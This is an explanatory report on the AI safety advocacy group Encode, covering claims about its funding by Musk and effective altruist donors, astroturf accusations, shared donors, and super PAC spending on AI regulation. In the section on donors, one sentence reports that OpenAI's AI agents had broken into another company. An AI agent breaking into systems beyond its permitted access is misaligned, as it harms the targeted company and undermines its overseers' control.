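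There is no public evidence that Musk gave money directly to Encode. A direct gift would contradict Calvin's explicit denial and break Encode's donation policy. OpenAI has not pointed to any payment to Encode or its former sponsors in the Musk Foundation's tax returns, though those would not show a personal gift. Musk was also a party to the lawsuit, so OpenAI could demand documents from him as well as from Encode, and it had every reason to publicise any payment it found. OpenAI's silence is only moderate evidence that there was no payment, because courts often keep discovery material confidential.

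Musk has a possible indirect link to Encode through FLI, to which he donated $10 million in January 2015 for a research programme on keeping AI beneficial. That summer FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, using his money and a smaller contribution from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. Encode was founded five years later, and FLI's grant to it came in 2024. By then FLI had sold cryptocurrency donated by Vitalik Buterin for about $665 million.

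Even if FLI had spent none of Musk's $10 million and had mixed it with Buterin's gift, Musk's share of the pool would have been about 1.5%, or roughly $3,700 of Encode's $250,000 grant. The true figure is probably lower, since FLI committed most of Musk's 2015 money to research within months. Musk may also have given more later. Reuters reported in 2023 that the EU's transparency register showed the Musk Foundation as FLI's main funder. Doubling his contribution to allow for this raises his share to only about 3%, or $7,300 of the grant.

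Nothing suggests that Musk had a say in FLI's choice of grantees, although he was one of its external advisers for years and could in principle have influenced it without paying for the grant. FLI also rated his company, xAI, below OpenAI in its December 2024 safety index, giving xAI a D-minus and OpenAI a D-plus.

There is even less evidence that Encode coordinated with Musk. Before filing the brief, Encode's lawyers emailed the parties to ask whether they objected. Musk's side consented, while OpenAI's did not. Such emails are an ordinary courtesy in litigation, and this is the only documented contact between Encode and Musk's side. On its page about Musk, OpenAI alleges that he ran a smear campaign through intermediaries and coordinated with Zuckerberg. Even if both allegations are true, they do not show that Encode took part.

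Encode and Musk did both oppose the restructuring, and Musk publicly endorsed Encode's earlier California bill, SB 1047. But Encode also campaigned for SB 53, which imposes duties on xAI as well as OpenAI, and according to Page, Encode has criticised Musk in public.

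## Effective altruism money as an argument against AI safety groups

The claim about effective altruism starts from donors who give openly and in large sums, whereas the claim about Musk depends on a donor nobody has found. Critics say that groups campaigning for AI regulation pose as independent, or as the voice of ordinary people, while a few rich people linked to the movement fund most of them. The usual word for this is astroturf, meaning a fake grassroots movement.

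Effective altruism began with charitable giving. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Many people in the movement later decided that preventing human extinction could do more good than almost anything else, and that advanced AI was a likely cause of extinction. Some took jobs at AI companies, and others began to fund research and advocacy. The biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

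### How the charge developed

In 2023, people who wanted more AI regulation were criticizing AI safety groups over effective altruism money, though officials and investors who oppose regulation now make that criticism most loudly. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Federal law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries.

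Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that a focus on extinction would draw Congress away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also feared that licensing advanced AI would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. But Open Philanthropy had written in August 2022 that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it said it expected no particular worldview.

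Encode became part of this dispute in 2024 through SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic AI risks. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* attacked the "Effective Altruism-based" Center for AI Safety for co-sponsoring and drafting the bill. The centre was a co-sponsor, and Open Philanthropy had given it $5.2 million in late 2022. But Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action also co-sponsored the bill, as the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out in a defence of it. In California, outside groups can openly sponsor a bill and help negotiate its text. Encode's main early funder, Omidyar Network, was not an effective altruist organisation.

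In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI and crypto czar, widened the attack to the whole field by blaming American distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups and traces much of their money to four donors: Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Sacks also cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap is poor evidence that donations changed American minds, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

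Open Philanthropy answered that it believes in technological progress and funds nonpartisan work on AI's risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. His reply is now somewhat dated. Forlini cites a 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. By then, though, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were also warning loudly about AI.

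A few weeks before the "complex" post, Sacks accused safety advocates of serving themselves or hidden billionaires. That same week, OpenAI's Jason Kwon defended the subpoena to Encode. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that several groups said they saw both men's comments as attempts to intimidate critics.

The industry's political fundraisers used similar language. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. When it launched in August 2025, its leaders warned of "a vast force out there" that wanted to slow AI down, according to Fortune (2025). By spring 2026, pro-industry super PACs were calling safety advocates "doomers", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In September 2026 the Pentagon used the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

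### The case against Encode

The most detailed criticism of Encode's connections is the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). The conservative outlet described how Encode and another nonprofit, the Secure AI Project, campaigned together in three Republican-run states for laws that would make AI companies publish safety plans.

In Nebraska, the two groups hired the same lobbying firm within days of each other in early January and had together spent nearly $50,000 by mid-March. A Republican introduced their bill on 15 January. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, who introduced a bill days later. Encode also paid for a poll there and used the results in mass text messages urging voters to contact their representatives. In Tennessee, the two groups run an organisation called Tennesseans for AI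 Safety.

The Examiner complains that Encode has ties to the Left. It cited Sneha Revanur's internship with Cori Bush, then a Democratic member of Congress, and a deleted blog post criticising the immigration enforcement agency. It also wrote that recent tax filings show continuing grants to Encode from funders linked to Pierre Omidyar and to major Democratic donors, but it gave no amounts. The link to effective altruism is through the Secure AI Project, which does not disclose its donors and whose leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy.

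Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, replied that Encode is nonpartisan and works with policymakers in both parties. The Secure AI Project said that the public overwhelmingly supports AI safeguards and that many legislators approach it first. Neither published reply addressed funding.

The Examiner is right that the groups work together, and they do so fairly openly. A California State Assembly analysis lists both as official sponsors of SB 53, along with Economic Security California Action. The timing of the bills is weaker evidence, because a group that helps prepare a bill normally hires lobbyists before the bill is introduced, and Fiefia had probably settled on the Utah bill before Encode's money arrived. Even so, a gift from any group to a legislator days before a bill appears invites suspicion.

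Tennesseans for AI Safety comes closest to astroturf, because organisations based in Washington and San Francisco run it. It is also in some tension with Revanur's May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism. She said Encode had moved away from student volunteers because they seldom produced political results, and that she could not credibly claim to be the voice of the people. Encode now prefers to bring in groups with their own grievances, such as mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths.

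If Encode AI Corporation made the Utah donation itself, it is almost certainly not a 501(c)(3), because 501(c)(3) charities may not give money to candidates. That strengthens the case that it is a 501(c)(4).

### How far Encode's donors fit the description

The funding that critics cite is real. Weiss-Blatt puts the total for work on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion over the years. Compact puts the figure for six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism at $1.25 billion in 2025 alone, but that sum is not limited to AI, and the movement also gives heavily to causes such as global health.

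Two of the four donors on Weiss-Blatt's list, Tallinn and Buterin, supplied most or all of the money for Encode's largest recorded grants, which came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). SFF fits the description of effective altruism money better than FLI does. In the round that backed Encode, it also recommended $117,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. FLI shares the movement's fear of human extinction but has sought allies far outside it. Its president, Max Tegmark, helped convene a conference that led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck and the AFL-CIO signed. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile account in a partisan newsletter, treats such alliances as a disguise.

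The Heising-Simons and Archewell foundations are not effective altruist funders, and neither are the youth charities on Encode's list. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest donor in Weiss-Blatt's account, is not on the list. Encode names funders only as examples, so this omission is decent evidence that Coefficient Giving is not a major donor, but not proof that it has never given.

Accepting such money is hardly damning in itself, because OpenAI has taken it too. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 for AI safety work, more than 35 times the SFF and FLI money recorded for Encode. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, to help investigate how its AI agents had broken into another company.

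### Shared donors and former colleagues

Critics often infer coordination from a common donor. They could point to SFF's 2025 list, which includes $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $383,000 for the Secure AI Project and $150,000 for LASST, the legal group whose founder signed Encode's court brief. But the same list includes $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. A donor trying to run a single campaign would probably choose a less varied set of groups.

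Encode's own account is better evidence of coordination. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Billen runs monthly calls for hundreds of allies who oppose federal efforts to override state AI laws. They include socially conservative groups, bereaved parents, singers in Nashville and actors in Hollywood. Effective altruist donors aren't needed to explain why most of these allies joined, since AI threatens something each of them cares about. But the calls do show that Encode helps organise them.

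Encode's staff links to other AI safety groups are limited. Two of the ten people on its team page, Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail, came from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Claire Larkin was chief of staff at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and Jesse Rothman ran an AI task force at the Council on Criminal Justice. Moves like Calvin's and McGrail's suggest shared views and make it easy for two groups to talk, but they do not show that a former employer gives orders or still pays anyone. Horizon's fellowship was a stronger link, because an outside nonprofit paid people while they worked in Congress.

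The industry side also hires from its own circle. Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future, had advised Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped set up both groups.

### Whether donors' motives discredit the policy

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that a policy is bad from who paid for the campaign behind it. Adelstein is right that if AI might cause human extinction, the fact that some rich people agree is no reason to dismiss the risk. Anyone can read SB 53 and judge its safety disclosures without knowing who supports Encode. Motives matter more when the public has to take an advocate's word, as with a poll the advocate commissioned.

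This reply does not answer Raji's 2023 complaint, which concerns attention. Rich donors can make one set of dangers prominent even if every argument they fund is honest. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, warned Bordelon that Congress might make only one attempt at AI legislation before losing interest. Encode is a poor example of the problem, since it has also campaigned on sexual deepfakes and children's use of AI companions.

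Revanur's own account, given years later, also places her interest in catastrophic risk before the SFF and FLI grants. She said that friends had failed to persuade her, but that using ChatGPT, released in November 2022, changed her mind in her first year of college.

Donors did not get everything they might have wanted from SB 53 either. Legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and Encode had to give up a requirement for outside audits.

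### Whether Anthropic's investors profit

A more serious argument is that some donors own part of an AI company, Anthropic, and could benefit if the campaigns they fund led to regulation that kept new competitors out. Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 investment round, and Moskovitz joined it. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from the investment would go back into philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, argued that rules for the most advanced models fall hardest on companies that already have vast resources. SB 53 partly supports Levine's point, because it gives lighter reporting duties to developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

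Anthropic could still gain. Revanur said one of Encode's most effective methods is to find something a few companies already do voluntarily and make it compulsory for all. This is a sensible way to pass a law, but such a law costs little for companies that already comply and more for those that do not. An investor in a cautious company could therefore favour it for selfish reasons as well as good ones.

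Other critics think the same financial ties make safety groups too gentle on the industry. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. The movement's expected funding partly supports that worry. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their stock market listings. People waiting to give away Anthropic shares have a reason to prefer disclosure laws to a ban on building more powerful models. This criticism contradicts the claim that the money makes safety groups hostile to the industry when both are made about the same grant.

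### The sums on each side

Encode's opponents have had far more money than Encode. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It spent $8.2 million opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who had sponsored the New York AI law that Encode helped pass. That is about 160 times what Encode reported spending on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025. Bores lost the race, but the winner later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

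Leading the Future's funding then slowed. Brockman and his wife gave the super PAC $25 million and had been expected to give the same amount again, but in June 2026 he told OpenAI staff that they had no plans to do so, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The super PAC reported no new donations from July to September. By mid-October it had spent $28.4 million, and it and its affiliates still had more than $20 million.

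Supporters of regulation had meanwhile become large spenders themselves. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors put $48 million into the 2026 races. The two totals may not cover the same kinds of spending, but it is no longer safe to call the safety side the poor one in elections. Its money is also not all philanthropic. Anthropic has a commercial interest in AI policy and is openly paying to influence it. The company has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal efforts to override state AI laws, according to *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026). Encode's donation policy would rule out such a gift.

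Some of the smaller gifts fit less well with the theory that a few billionaires are in control. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed to counter Leading the Future, although strict regulation could reduce their employer's value. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he gave because he feared Leading the Future's money would scare politicians into silence about AI.
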